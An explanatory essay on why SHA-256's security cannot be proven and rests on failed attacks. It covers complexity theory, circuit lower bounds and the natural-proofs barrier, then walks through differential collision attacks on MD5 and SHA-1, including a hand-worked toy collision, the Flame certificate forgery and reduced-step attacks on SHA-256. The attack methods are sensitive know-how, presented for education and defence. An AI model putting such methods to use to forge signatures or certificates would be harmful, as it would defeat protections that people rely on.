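"Polynomial" and "exponential" describe how running time grows as n increases without limit, but SHA-256's digest always has 256 bits. stolfilocal (2014), in a reply drafted for a Bitcoin forum, points out that these definitions stop separating easy problems from hard ones when the size is bounded. A program could store a table with one preimage for each possible digest and answer any request with a single lookup. Inverting SHA-256 therefore formally takes constant time and is among the easiest problems in P, even though the table would have about 10^77 entries.

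Theorists can restore the growth by imagining a family of similar functions with longer and longer digests, but a theorem about the growth rate across the family implies nothing about any single member. The draft illustrates this with three invented running times, evaluated here for n = 256.

| Steps needed | Type of growth | Steps at n = 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^200 × n | polynomial | about 10^202 |
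| 10 × n^50 | polynomial | about 10^121 |
| 10 × 1.00000000000001^n | exponential | about 10 |

The only usable algorithm of the three is the exponential one.

OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT is a real example. The main factor in its running time is 2^(C · n log log n / √(log n)), where n is the number of variables and C is a constant. This eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c > 0. To use the algorithm on SHA-256, an attacker would write the function as a list of 3-SAT conditions, normally with a variable for every intermediate bit. The function's 600 additions of 32-bit numbers alone produce 19,200 such bits. If C is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the algorithm takes about 2^19,500 steps, while brute force takes 2^256. The algorithm would beat brute force only if C were below about 1/76.

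A useful guarantee for SHA-256 would have to include numbers, for instance that no attack has a 50% chance of finding a preimage in fewer than 2^250 operations. Cryptographers call this kind of guarantee concrete security.

### One-way functions and Impagliazzo's five worlds

Theorists capture average-case hardness with the one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to invert on almost all its outputs. The exact definition uses the usual preimage test, in which the attacker receives f(x) for a random n-bit input x and wins by returning any input with that output. The function f is one-way if some program computes it in polynomial time and if, for every polynomial-time attacker (including attackers that use random choices) and every fixed k,

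P(the attacker wins) < 1/n^k for all sufficiently large n.

This takes care of the rare hard cases, but n still has to grow.

If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, because a fast program for NP questions could recover an input bit by bit. Given a digest y, the attacker asks whether any 400-bit message that begins with 0 has digest y. If so, the first bit is 0, and otherwise it is 1. The attacker keeps that bit, asks the same about the second, and has a complete preimage after 400 questions. The same procedure finds collisions if the attacker asks about pairs of messages.

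Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist. In 1995 Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with everything proved by then, and illustrated them with a schoolteacher who wants to set problems that the young mathematician Gauss can't solve.

| World | What is true there | What it means for hashing |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as strong | No one-way functions |
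| Heuristica | NP has hard instances, but they are hard to come by | No one-way functions |
| Pessiland | Hard instances are easy to produce, but not together with their solutions | No one-way functions |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, public-key encryption does not | Preimage resistance is possible; collision resistance is uncertain |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | One-way functions exist, and the usual public-key assumptions also give collision resistance |

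In Heuristica, the teacher would take about as long to find a hard problem as Gauss would take to solve it. In Pessiland, the teacher can easily set problems that defeat Gauss, but can't show the class an answer. Minicrypt is the first world where the teacher can embarrass Gauss, by picking a secret x, writing f(x) on the board, and revealing x at the end of the lesson. A website that stores a password's digest also depends on being able to create a puzzle together with its solution.

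John Rompel proved in 1990 that any one-way function can be used to build digital signatures and a family of hash functions with a form of second-preimage resistance. Full collision resistance seems to need more, because Daniel Simon showed in 1998 that it cannot be built from a one-way function used only as a black box. A proof that one-way functions exist might therefore leave open whether collision-resistant hash functions exist.

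These worlds also differ only in growth rates, so SHA-256 could still have a fatal flaw in Cryptomania and might be safe to use in Algorithmica.

### What a proof of P = NP would change

Pebblebed expects that a proof of P = NP would break all practical cryptography and "generally destroy the world in which we live". Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer quoted by Basu and Sabin, is more careful. He thinks almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice".

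The difference lies in the exponent and the constant. Suppose someone finds a general method that inverts n-bit hash functions in n^32 steps. That is polynomial, so one-way functions would not exist. But for a 256-bit hash, the method would take 256^32 = 2^256 steps, the same as brute force. An n^16 method would take 2^128 steps, which is still out of reach, while an n^6 method would take about 280 trillion, which a large computer could finish in an afternoon.

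The constant could be even larger. In the early 1970s, Leonid Levin found a program that will invert hash functions in polynomial time if P = NP, and anyone can write it down today. It runs every possible program side by side, giving longer programs a smaller share of the time, and tests each output by hashing it. If one of these programs is a fast inverter, Levin's program is slower than it by only a constant factor. But each extra bit in the inverter's code doubles that factor, so an inverter of 1,000 bits (125 bytes) would run about 2^1,000 times slower than on its own.

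A proof of P = NP could therefore provide a practical attack, an attack too slow to use, or no explicit algorithm at all. An AI that found the first kind of proof could break SHA-256 and nearly all other cryptography. But even if P ≠ NP, an attack that exploits SHA-256's own design could still break it.

### Attacks that exist but that nobody can find

Collision resistance has a stranger problem because, as Rogaway and Shrimpton pointed out, a fast program that prints a collision certainly exists, but nobody knows how to write it. For SHA-256, the program only needs to contain two colliding 257-bit messages, so about a hundred bytes would be enough.

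Complexity theory usually avoids this difficulty by using a family of hash functions, with a key that anyone may know selecting one function from the family. The definition fixes the attacker's program before the key is picked at random. With enough possible keys, no program of reasonable length can store a collision for each. SHA-256 has no key, only one set of published constants, so an attacker can write the program after the function is fixed.

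Phillip Rogaway proposed a different remedy in 2006, under the heading of "human ignorance". He leaves the unprovable claim out of the theorem and proves an explicit connection instead. Suppose a system signs the digests of messages, and a program forges a signature on a message that the owner never signed. If that message has the same digest as one the owner did sign, the two messages are a collision, and anyone running the program can print them. If its digest is new, the program has broken the signature method itself. The theorem is a recipe for turning a forging program into a collision or a broken signature method. Someone who believes that nobody can find a SHA-256 collision, and that the signature method is sound, can conclude that nobody can forge a signature. A more capable searcher might make the belief about collisions false, but the theorem would still hold because it doesn't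 assume that collisions are hard to find.

Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange showed in 2013 that the same problem extends well beyond collisions. They found that attacks taking far fewer than 2^128 steps exist against ciphers and public-key systems to which cryptographers assign 128-bit security. For the elliptic curve P-256, an attack of about 2^85 steps works if it starts with the right table of precomputed values. Computing that table takes about 2^170 steps, so the attack is impractical. The system would still count as broken under a definition that considers only the attack's running time.

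SHA-256 preimages have an attack like this too, using a method that Martin Hellman published in 1980.

1. Hash a starting value, turn the digest into a new input, hash that, and continue for a long chain. Store only the two ends.
2. Repeat with many starting values and several slightly different rules for turning digests into inputs, until the chains cover most of the 2^256 possible inputs.
3. Given a target digest, continue the chain from it until it reaches a stored end.
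4. Recompute that chain from its start. The input just before the target is the preimage.

For a random 256-bit input, the best balance between table size and search time is a table of about 2^171 entries and a search of about 2^171 steps. Building the table takes about 2^256 hash computations, as many as the brute-force search it replaces. SHA-256's preimage resistance thus depends on nobody finding a way to obtain such a table, or a more effective aid, with less computation than that.

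### How little anyone can prove

Circuits give mathematicians a way to study hardness at a fixed size. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one by a rule such as AND or XOR. Any program that handles inputs of one size corresponds to some circuit, with any tables built in. So if inverting SHA-256 needed a circuit of at least 2^150 gates, no algorithm of any kind could do it much more cheaply. (Circuits are no help with collisions, since a circuit that outputs a fixed pair of messages has nothing to compute.)

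Almost every function that turns 256 bits into a single bit needs a circuit of about 2^248 gates. Claude Shannon showed this in 1949 by counting circuits and functions and finding that the functions far outnumber the smaller circuits. But his argument doesn't identify any specific function that is this hard.

The known lower bounds on the number of gates needed to compute specific functions are tiny. Most come from gate elimination. The prover fixes one input bit, or replaces it with a simple combination of others, and shows that this makes at least three gates redundant. If the remaining function is always complicated enough to repeat the step, a circuit with n inputs must have at least about 3n gates. Norbert Blum proved a bound of about 3n in 1984. The next improvement, in *A better-than-3n lower bound for the circuit complexity of an explicit function* (Find, Golovnev and colleagues,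 2016), raised the 3 to 3 + 1/86, which adds about three gates for a 256-bit input.

Later work raised the record lower bound to 3.1n gates, or about 794 for 256 bits. A circuit that computes SHA-256 on one block has roughly 100,000. The proofs cover only functions whose structure suits the method, and inverting SHA-256 is not one of them. Cryptographers hope that inverting it takes 2^256 hash computations, or about 2^171 for a circuit with Hellman's table built in, not counting the work of building the table.

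Proofs that a function is harder to invert than to compute are just as weak. In 1992 Alain Hiltgen constructed functions that provably take about twice as many gates to invert as to compute. A website that relied on this result alone could guarantee only that recovering a password takes about twice as much computation as checking one.

A result in OpenAI's paper on matrix multiplication has broken the 3.1n record. The result is a lower bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether all the items in a list are different. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that OpenAI had not pointed out its significance. After publication, Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed that it gives the first lower bound on general Boolean circuits that grows faster than the length of the input. On 5 December 2026, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's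 ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) supplied a Lean proof of the step from OpenAI's theorem to ordinary circuits.

The new limit is proportional to n(log n)^η, where η is a positive number whose value the proof doesn't give. For an n-bit list of 2^w items, each 2w bits long, the audit's formula implies that a circuit needs more than (n × w^η − 3n)/4 gates, which is above zero only when w^η exceeds 3. If η were 0.1, the list would need more than 2^59,000 items before the theorem excluded any circuit. Element distinctness is also an easy problem, because a computer can sort the list and compare neighbours, so the true number of gates can't be much above n log n.

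The algebraic lower bound is also modest. The proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that computing the permanent, a polynomial in the entries of an n × n matrix, takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) additions and multiplications for some constant c. For a 256 × 256 matrix with c = 1, that is 65,536 operations, equal to the number of entries in the matrix.

Small improvements could still have large consequences for P versus NP. *Cross the hardness-magnification threshold*, an entry in an online list of open problems, describes a theorem by Igor Oliveira, Ján Pich and Rahul Santhanam about telling functions with small circuits from functions without them, given the complete N-bit table of a function's values. If this problem needs N^(1+ε) gates for some fixed ε above zero, then some problem in NP has no polynomial-size circuits, and therefore P ≠ NP. The limit for element distinctness applies to a different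 problem and grows more slowly than N^(1+ε). According to Faisal, Zamir illustrated the change by suggesting that a 1% chance of a proof of P versus NP the day before might now be 5%, but stressed that this does not make a proof likely.

### Why ordinary proofs of hardness defeat themselves

In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found a reason for the slow progress, and it involves cryptography directly. Many known proofs that a function has no small circuit work by finding a property that the function has and that no function with a small circuit has. Razborov and Rudich called such a proof natural if the property meets two further conditions:

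- A program can check it in polynomial time from the complete table of the function's values.
- A sizeable share of all functions have it, at least one in some fixed power of the table's length.

Both conditions seem harmless. Most functions are hard, so a property that marks hardness should hold for many functions, and mathematicians tend to work with properties they can calculate.

But an attacker can also use a property like this to break ciphers. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from random ones. Cryptographers can build one from any one-way function, and a practical candidate is HMAC, a construction that uses SHA-256 with a secret key. An attacker with a natural property can test an unknown function as follows.

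1. Query it on every input of m bits and write down the table of 2^m results.
2. Check whether the table has the property.
3. If it does, the function has no small circuit, so it can't be the pseudorandom one. A truly random function passes often enough for repeated tests to tell the two apart.

The attack takes a fixed power of 2^m steps, but the key can be far longer than m. If the designer of the pseudorandom function uses a key of k = m^10 bits, the function still has a circuit of polynomial size, and the attack takes only about 2^(c·k^(1/10)) steps for some constant c, compared with 2^k for trying every key. With a large enough exponent in place of 10, the same argument defeats any pseudorandom function whose claimed security is 2^(k^ε) for a fixed ε above zero.

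So if pseudorandom functions of that strength exist, no natural proof can show that an NP problem needs more than polynomial-size circuits. Most cryptographers believe such functions exist. If they are right, proving hardness anywhere near what SHA-256 needs will require a non-natural proof. The gap between 3.1n and 2^171 is therefore poor evidence that SHA-256 is weak, because the usual methods would have failed to close it even if the function were as strong as its designers hoped.

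Two other barriers rule out more proof methods. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that no argument can settle P versus NP if it would still hold when every program had access to the same black box, because some boxes make P equal to NP and others make them differ. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson extended this barrier to arguments that add certain algebraic techniques. A proof can in principle get past all three barriers. The proof of VP ≠ VNP combines an argument about matrix rank with diagonalization, which means constructing something that differs from every item on a list. But Fortnow, in Computational Complexity, sees no method in it for handling the full power of computation on bits.

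### A conjecture supported by failed attacks

A proof of P ≠ NP would add almost nothing to what we know about the security of SHA-256. A proof that one-way functions exist would be more relevant, but it would still only describe how hardness changes as input sizes grow, perhaps for quite different functions. There are proven lower bounds on the number of queries needed to attack an ideal hash function, but they don't apply to an attacker who reads SHA-256's code.

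Users of SHA-256 rely on the conjecture that nobody will find a preimage with far fewer than 2^256 hash computations, or a collision with far fewer than 2^128. The evidence for this conjecture is empirical. Cryptanalysts have attacked SHA-256 for more than two decades, and their published collision attacks work only on reduced versions of it.

These attacks may have failed because no shortcut exists, in which case greater intelligence would not help. They may also have failed because the shortcut requires ideas that people haven't tried, and then the record is weak evidence against a future AI succeeding. The exponential-time hypothesis had stood for 27 years when OpenAI refuted it, although people had studied it for less time than the ciphers of the 1970s, and far less money depended on it than depends on SHA-256.

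## How a collision attack works: MD5 and SHA-1

Cryptanalysts have broken two hash functions that much of the internet relied on, MD5 and SHA-1, more through new ideas than through faster computers. Ronald Rivest designed MD5 in 1991, and SHA-1 became a NIST standard in 1995. MD5 has a 128-bit digest, so a brute-force search for a collision takes about 2^64 hash computations. A method published in 2009 takes about 2^16, which one processor core can do in less than a hundredth of a second.

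Researchers broke both functions with differential cryptanalysis, which studies how a difference between two inputs spreads through a computation. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir made the method public in the early 1990s as an attack on ciphers. Most attacks on ciphers and hash functions are forms of differential cryptanalysis, as the hash-function designer Aumasson explains in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026).

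### A collision worked by hand

A toy hash function small enough for pencil and paper shows the method. A message is four numbers from 0 to 15, called w1 to w4, and all sums wrap around at 16, so 15 + 3 = 2. The rule R doubles a number and subtracts 15 if the result is 16 or more. (In binary, this moves each of the four bits one place to the left and brings the leftmost bit round to the right.) Starting from the values 3 and 5, each step computes

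new value = R(last value) + the value before that + the next message number

Steps 1 to 4 use w1 to w4, and steps 5 to 8 use them again. The eight steps produce the values x1 to x8, and the digest is x7 and x8. The digest is 8 bits long, so brute force needs about 20 messages to find a collision. A differential attack goes as follows.

1. **Choose a small difference.** Let w1 be 8 higher in the second message than in the first. Then x1 also differs by 8.
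2. **Trace how it spreads.** Step 2 uses R(x1). If x1 is below 8 in the first message, R(x1) is 1 higher in the second message, and otherwise it is 1 lower. Step 3 uses x1 itself, which differs by 8.
3. **Find a path on which it cancels.** Make w2 lower by 1 and w3 higher by 8 in the second message. The first change cancels the difference in step 2, as long as x1 is below 8. The second cancels the one in step 3, because 8 + 8 wraps around to 0. From then on the two computations are identical.
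4. **Derive the conditions.** Steps 5 to 7 use the same message numbers again, so the same difference appears and cancels if x5 is below 8. The first message therefore has to meet two conditions, x1 < 8 and x5 < 8.
5. **Use the free parts of the message to meet them.** Since x1 = 13 + w1, any w1 from 3 to 10 meets the first condition. The value x5 depends on the whole message and is harder to steer, so the attacker tries different values of w4, which has no effect before step 4. Half of them work.

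If w1 = 6, w2 = 9 and w3 = 4, then choosing w4 = 2 makes x5 = 15, and the attempt fails. Choosing w4 = 3 makes x5 = 1, and the two messages collide.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First message | 6 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Second message | 14 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 14 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| Value, first message | 3 | 4 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Value, second message | 11 | 4 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 2 |

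Both messages have the digest (7, 2). The attack takes two attempts on average, compared with about 20 for brute force.

The attacker can satisfy the conditions in the early steps with almost no work by choosing suitable message numbers. Each condition in the later steps has a one-in-two chance of holding, so it doubles the work. A third pass through the message would add a condition on x9, a fourth would add one on x13, and after about six passes the attack would be no better than guessing. Designers use many steps so that an attack has to meet more of these conditions.

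### How the attack on SHA-1 works

SHA-1 keeps five 32-bit values instead of two and takes 80 steps instead of eight. An attacker who changes one bit in one step has to make corrections in the next five steps to cancel the change. Cryptanalysts call this six-step pattern a local collision.

The attacker can't place these corrections freely. A message block supplies only sixteen 32-bit words, and a fixed rule computes the other 64 by combining four earlier words with XOR (which gives 1 where two bits differ) and rotating the result by one bit. Any change to the sixteen words therefore causes further changes throughout the 80 steps. The attacker needs a pattern of changes that obeys this rule and starts very few local collisions in the later steps. Wang, Yin and Yu (2005), in *Finding Collisions in the Full SHA-1*, estimated that each late local collision holds with a probability of about 2^−3.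 At that rate, a pattern with 27 or more of them would take at least as much work as the 2^80 computations of brute force.

Earlier researchers had placed three restrictions on these patterns: two simplified the start of the path, and the third required every difference to vanish by the last step. No known pattern for the full 80 steps met all three and stayed under the limit. Wang and colleagues dropped all three restrictions, which reduced the smallest number of late local collisions to 25, and then dealt with the two problems this caused.

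The first problem was that some differences survived to the end of the block. Wang and colleagues solved it by adding a second block. SHA-1's compression function adds its starting value to its result, so a second pair of blocks that follows a similar path with all the signs reversed cancels the differences left by the first pair.

The second problem was the untidy start, where local collisions overlapped or began before the first step. Wang and colleagues built a complicated path through the first sixteen steps by hand, using two features of the function:

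- **Carries.** A difference of 1 between two numbers can show up as one changed bit or as several, because 1 = 2 − 1 = 4 − 2 − 1. By controlling the carries, the attacker can create extra bit differences where they are needed to cancel others.
- **The IF function.** Some steps compute "if x then y, else z" on each bit. If x is 1, a difference in z disappears, so by fixing one bit the attacker can decide whether a difference passes through.

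The final path left 70 conditions in steps 23 to 77 that the attacker could not directly control. A program can check three of these by step 24 and abandon most candidates there. Testing each surviving candidate takes about as much work as two SHA-1 computations, and the candidate has to meet the other 67 conditions by chance. The first block therefore takes about 2 × 2^67 = 2^68 computations. The second takes about the same, so the total is 2^69, roughly 2,000 times fewer than brute force.

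Running 2^69 computations was impractical in 2005, so Wang and colleagues tested the method on a version of SHA-1 reduced to 58 steps. That attack needed about 2^33 computations, and they published the colliding messages.

### MD5 from first collision to cyberweapon

MD5 has 64 steps and uses each of its sixteen message words four times, much as the toy function uses each number twice. Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found a weakness in its compression function in 1993, but the software industry kept using MD5. In 2004 a volunteer project called MD5CRK was trying to find a collision by brute force. It stopped after a team led by Xiaoyun Wang presented collisions that year.

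The computation needed to find an MD5 collision then fell quickly. Financial Cryptography's *How to Break MD5 and Other Hash Functions* (2005) reports that Wang's team needed about an hour on an IBM supercomputer, while Vlastimil Klima, who had tried to reconstruct their method, claimed a collision in eight hours on a 1.6 GHz laptop. A modern smartphone is more than powerful enough to find one.

The first collisions were hard to exploit because both messages had to begin with the same text and could differ only in a short stretch of random-looking data in the middle. In a chosen-prefix collision, the attacker starts with two different texts, such as certificates for two different people, and appends data to each in two stages until the digests match.

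1. Append random data to both texts until the difference between their running values belongs to a large set of differences that the attacker knows how to remove. This is a birthday search, and it gets cheaper as the set grows.
2. Remove the difference piece by piece with a series of block pairs, each of which follows a differential path.

After that, the attacker can add any shared ending to both texts, since the running values are equal. Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger introduced this attack on MD5 in 2007. In 2008 a larger team ran a version of it on 200 PlayStation 3 consoles and forged a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website.

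Someone had also used the method for espionage. In May 2012 security teams in Iran, Russia and Hungary discovered Flame, spyware found mostly on computers in the Middle East. It spread within a local network by posing as Microsoft's update service and offering a fake update with a valid signature. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) describes how the attackers got that signature.

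A Microsoft licensing service issued certificates automatically and still signed them with MD5. These certificates could already be used to sign programs for older versions of Windows. Windows Vista and later rejected the certificates because they contained a licensing field marked "critical" that those versions did not support. The attackers needed a certificate without this field, and Microsoft would not have signed one.

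The attackers therefore prepared two certificates with the same MD5 digest, had Microsoft sign the ordinary one, and moved the signature to the other. Everything after the colliding blocks had to be the same in both, including the unwanted field, so in the forged certificate they placed those bytes inside an obsolete field that Windows ignores. They also had to predict the serial number and dates that Microsoft's server would fill in, which was possible because the server assigned them in a regular way. The forged certificate is dated 19 February 2010.

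Only the forged half of the pair was ever found. Stevens recovered the colliding blocks of the missing half by guessing the small differences that a known type of attack would use and checking whether they cancelled. The way these differences spread through the hash computation matched no published attack. In a statement from his research institute, CWI, Stevens said the attack's design had "required world-class cryptanalysis".

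In a fuller reconstruction, *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, Fillinger and Stevens estimate that each collision took about 2^49.3 computations, or 40,000 processor-core hours. They prove that no choice of settings could have brought this below 2^46.6, while the best published attack took about 2^44.6. They found plenty of expertise but no sign of techniques better than the public ones. So at least one group had a working attack that cryptographers didn't know about, but it was less efficient than the best published one. The attackers' main advantage was that a company that had been phasing out MD5 since at least 2008 had overlooked one server.

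### SHA-1 from theory to a price list

Breaking SHA-1 in practice took another twelve years. Some researchers found actual collisions for reduced versions with more and more steps, while others improved the theoretical attack on the full function.

| Year | Result | Cost in SHA-1 computations |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Theoretical attack on all 80 steps | 2^69 |
| 2006 | Collision for 64 steps | 2^35 |
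| 2007 | Collision for 70 steps | 2^44 |
| 2010 | Collision for 73 steps | 2^50.7 |
| 2011 | Collision for 75 steps | 2^57.7 |
| 2013 | Better theoretical attack on all 80 steps | 2^61 |
| 2015 | Collision for all 80 steps, with a starting value the attacker chooses | 2^57.5 |
| 2017 | First collision for SHA-1 | 2^63.1 |
| 2020 | First chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 | 2^63.4 |

Researchers found the first collision for full SHA-1 on 15 January 2017, according to *Finding collisions for SHA-1*, a set of slides by Karpman (2018), who was one of them. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) reports that the attack took about 6,500 years of processor time and 100 years of graphics-processor time, spread over Google's data centres. Brute force would have taken more than 100,000 times as much work. The attack still took more than the 2^61 SHA-1 computations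 predicted in 2013, partly because graphics processors run such an attack less efficiently than they run plain hashing.

This collision took problem-solving as well as money. The path for the second block led to an unsolvable set of equations over the first few steps, and the usual remedies would have required too much computation. Stevens and colleagues rewrote the problem as a list of conditions like those in 3-SAT and gave it to a SAT solver, a program for such problems, which found a replacement path for the first eight steps. They were also lucky that the search for the second block took only about 40% of the expected work.

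They used the collision to make two PDF files that have the same SHA-1 digest but show different pictures. Both files contain the data for both pictures, and the colliding blocks determine which one a reader sees.

In 2020 Leurent and Peyrin presented the first chosen-prefix collision for SHA-1 in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*. They rented 900 gaming graphics cards for two months and paid $75,000, which included some time wasted on preparation. They estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000 and an ordinary collision $11,000. In 2012 Bruce Schneier expected an ordinary collision to cost about $173,000 by 2018.

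Most of the progress on chosen-prefix collisions for SHA-1 came from increasing the number of differences the attacker can remove after the initial birthday search. If that number is S, the search takes about √(π × 2^160 / S) computations. In 2013 Stevens knew of 192 such differences, so the search took about 2^77 computations. Leurent and Peyrin combined up to eleven blocks in sequence and mapped which differences each sequence could remove. This raised S to roughly 2^38 and cut the search to about 2^62. The number of computations for the whole attack fell by a factor of about 13,000 in seven years, a reduction that did not depend on faster hardware.

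To show the danger, the researchers made two keys for PGP, a system for signing and encrypting email, one in a victim's name and one in the attacker's. A third party who certifies the attacker's key also unknowingly certifies the key in the victim's name, so the attacker can then sign documents as the victim.

Combining two weak hash functions adds less security than the length of the combined digest suggests. Some older protocols hashed a message with both MD5 and SHA-1 and joined the results into a 288-bit digest. An ideal hash function of that length would offer 144-bit security against collisions. But an attacker can find 64 SHA-1 collisions in sequence and use either colliding input at each of the 64 positions. This gives 2^64 messages with the same SHA-1 digest, enough for a fair chance that two of them also share an MD5 digest. Leurent and Peyrin estimate that this attack would cost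 $720,000.

### How much warning there was

Schneier reported the first SHA-1 attack in February 2005. That August, in *New Cryptanalytic Results Against SHA-1* (Schneier, 2005), he repeated a saying from inside the US National Security Agency, "Attacks always get better; they never get worse." The twelve years between the theoretical attack and a real collision were enough for an orderly replacement. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and banned it for new digital signatures from the end of 2013, more than three years before anyone published a collision.

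Many users ignored the warning. In 2017 SHA-1 certificates were still on sale, and up to 10% of credit card payment systems relied on them. In 2020 an older but still maintained version of GnuPG, the most common free PGP program, used SHA-1 by default to certify keys. Replacing a hash function is expensive, and delay seemed harmless as long as nobody had produced a collision.

The MD5 collisions of 2004 came with much less warning. Cryptographers knew of weaknesses in the compression function, but nobody had published an attack on the full hash function before Wang's team presented collisions. The long interval for SHA-1 also depended on the pace of a few small research groups. If an AI system made the same improvements in weeks, defenders would have far less time to migrate, or no time at all if an attacker kept the improvements secret.

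### Why preimages held

Fifteen years of better collision attacks did not bring anyone close to a practical preimage attack on MD5 or SHA-1. Sasaki and Aoki's *Finding Preimages in Full MD5 Faster Than Exhaustive Search* presented the first preimage attack on the full MD5 in 2009. It takes about 2^123.4 computations, about 24 times fewer than the 2^128 of exhaustive search, and needs 1.5 petabytes of memory. Later work reduced the memory to a few megabytes, but the computation only to about 2^121. A machine that computed MD5 at the Bitcoin network's rate would still need about 100 million years to complete the improved attack.

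The gap between the difficulty of finding collisions and preimages is even wider for MD4, the older hash function from which Rivest developed MD5. Finding a collision takes only a few hash computations, but the preimage attack in Aoki and Sasaki's *Preimage Attacks on One-Block MD4, 63-Step MD5 and More* takes 2^107.

Collisions are much easier to find than preimages because a differential path requires only that two digests match. The attacker can't use it to choose the shared digest, so it doesn't help in reaching a given target. It could in principle give a second preimage if someone else's message happened to meet all the conditions. In the toy function, one message in four does. But the SHA-1 path of Wang and colleagues fixes more than 200 bits in its first twelve steps alone, so the chance that a given block fits is below 1 in 2^200. In a collision attack, the attacker writes both messages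 and can set those bits.

Preimage attacks on MD5 use another method, called meet-in-the-middle. The attacker divides MD5's steps into two parts, each using a message word that the other does not. For many values of each word, the attacker computes forwards through one part and backwards through the other, looking for a pair of results that match in the middle. This finds a message with the right digest after about 2^117 computations, but only from a starting value that the attacker can't choose in advance. Linking that value to MD5's real starting value raises the total to 2^123.4 computations.

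The collision attacks did not break every use of these functions. Schneier noted in *SHA-1 Broken* (2005) that the attack on SHA-1 did not affect HMAC, because collisions don't matter there.

### Whether SHA-256 will follow

The attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 do not prove that SHA-256 will be broken too, but the three functions are close relatives. They all chain a compression function in the same way, add its starting value to its result, and mix 32-bit words with additions, rotations and simple bitwise functions such as IF. Wang and colleagues concluded that simple steps of this kind, together with carries, "actually facilitate, rather than prevent, differential attacks".

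A small change in a hash function's design can make collisions much harder to find. SHA-1's predecessor, SHA-0, is identical except that it lacks the one-bit rotation in the rule that expands the message. Finding a collision takes about 2^33.6 computations for SHA-0 and about 2^61 for SHA-1, so the rotation made the task more than a hundred million times harder. SHA-256's expansion rule is much more complicated and uses additions as well as XOR, and each step changes two values instead of one.

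SHA-256's longer digest also gives it a larger safety margin. The 2017 SHA-1 collision took about 2^17 times less work than brute force, which was enough to make the attack feasible. The same reduction against SHA-256 would leave 2^111 computations, or about 80,000 years at the Bitcoin network's rate. But the attacks on MD5 reduce the work by a factor of 2^48. A reduction that large would leave 2^80 computations for a SHA-256 collision, which hardware as fast as the Bitcoin network could finish in about 20 minutes.

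Cryptanalysts broke MD4, MD5, SHA-0 and SHA-1 with the same method, and one team did most of this work within about a year. The breaks are therefore not independent examples, and they are better evidence of the method's power than of how often hash functions fail. Cryptanalysts have since applied the method to SHA-256, and the number of its 64 steps they can attack is more direct evidence of its security than the failures of related functions.

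## How far published attacks on SHA-256 reach

The best published collision attack on SHA-256 covers 39 of its 64 steps, and the best preimage attack covers 47. Both require too much computation to carry out. Researchers have produced actual collisions for up to 36 steps and preimages for up to 20. All four records date from 2026. Before then, the theoretical records had not improved for more than a decade.

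### Inside one step

SHA-256's compression function cuts each 512-bit block into sixteen 32-bit words, W0 to W15, and its 256-bit running value into eight more, called a to h. A rule called the message schedule stretches the sixteen message words to 64, W0 to W63, one for each step. Step t computes two sums:

T1 = h + Σ1(e) + Ch(e, f, g) + K(t) + W(t)

T2 = Σ0(a) + Maj(a, b, c)

The new a is T1 + T2, and the new e is d + T1. The other six words move along one place, so b takes the old value of a, c takes the old value of b, and so on. All additions wrap around at 2^32, and K(t) is a public constant that differs from step to step. The remaining functions work bit by bit:

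- **Ch** ("choose") is the IF function from SHA-1: if e then f, else g.
- **Maj** takes the majority of the three bits in each position.
- **Σ0** combines three copies of a with XOR, after rotating them right by 2, 13 and 22 places. **Σ1** does the same to e, with rotations of 6, 11 and 25.

From W16 on, the schedule computes each word from four earlier ones:

W(t) = σ1(W(t−2)) + W(t−7) + σ0(W(t−15)) + W(t−16)

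The functions σ0 and σ1 resemble Σ0 and Σ1, except that one of the three copies is shifted instead of rotated, so some of its bits drop off the end.

### Why the attack on SHA-1 does not carry over

SHA-1's schedule uses only XOR and rotation. If flipping a certain message bit flips three bits of a later word, it flips the same three bits in every message. An attacker can therefore work out, before choosing a message, how a difference travels through all 80 steps.

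Addition makes XOR differences harder to predict, because carries make their spread depend on the values being added. An attacker could instead track arithmetic differences, which pass through additions unchanged, but XORs and rotations disturb them. As Aumasson puts it, addition and XOR each destroy linearity with respect to the other.

A changed word also stays in SHA-256's state for longer. Cancelling it can take corrections in the next eight schedule words, compared with five in SHA-1. In 2004 Philip Hawkes, Michael Paddon and Gregory Rose found that this nine-step pattern, called a local collision, holds with a probability of about 2^−39. The SHA-1 attack used 25 late local collisions at about 2^−3 each. Just four at 2^−39 would require more than the 2^128 computations of brute force. In *Analysis of Step-Reduced SHA-256* (2008), Mendel, Pramstaller and colleagues showed the limits of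 the SHA-1 techniques and had to invent a new type of difference pattern to make any progress. The practical collisions of that period covered only 18 steps.

### Collisions on 31 to 39 steps

Recent attacks use two message blocks and put the difference in the second. The attacker first solves the steps of the differential path with the most conditions. A solution to these steps alone usually works with only one particular running value at the start of the block.

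If the attacker may choose the starting value, the result is called a semi-free-start collision. One has been known for 39 steps since 2023, and finding the messages took two minutes on 26 processor threads. It does not break the hash function, because SHA-256 has a fixed starting value, and finding a first block that leads from it to the attacker's chosen 256-bit value is about as hard as finding a preimage. Cryptanalysts study these collisions because they can sometimes convert them into real ones.

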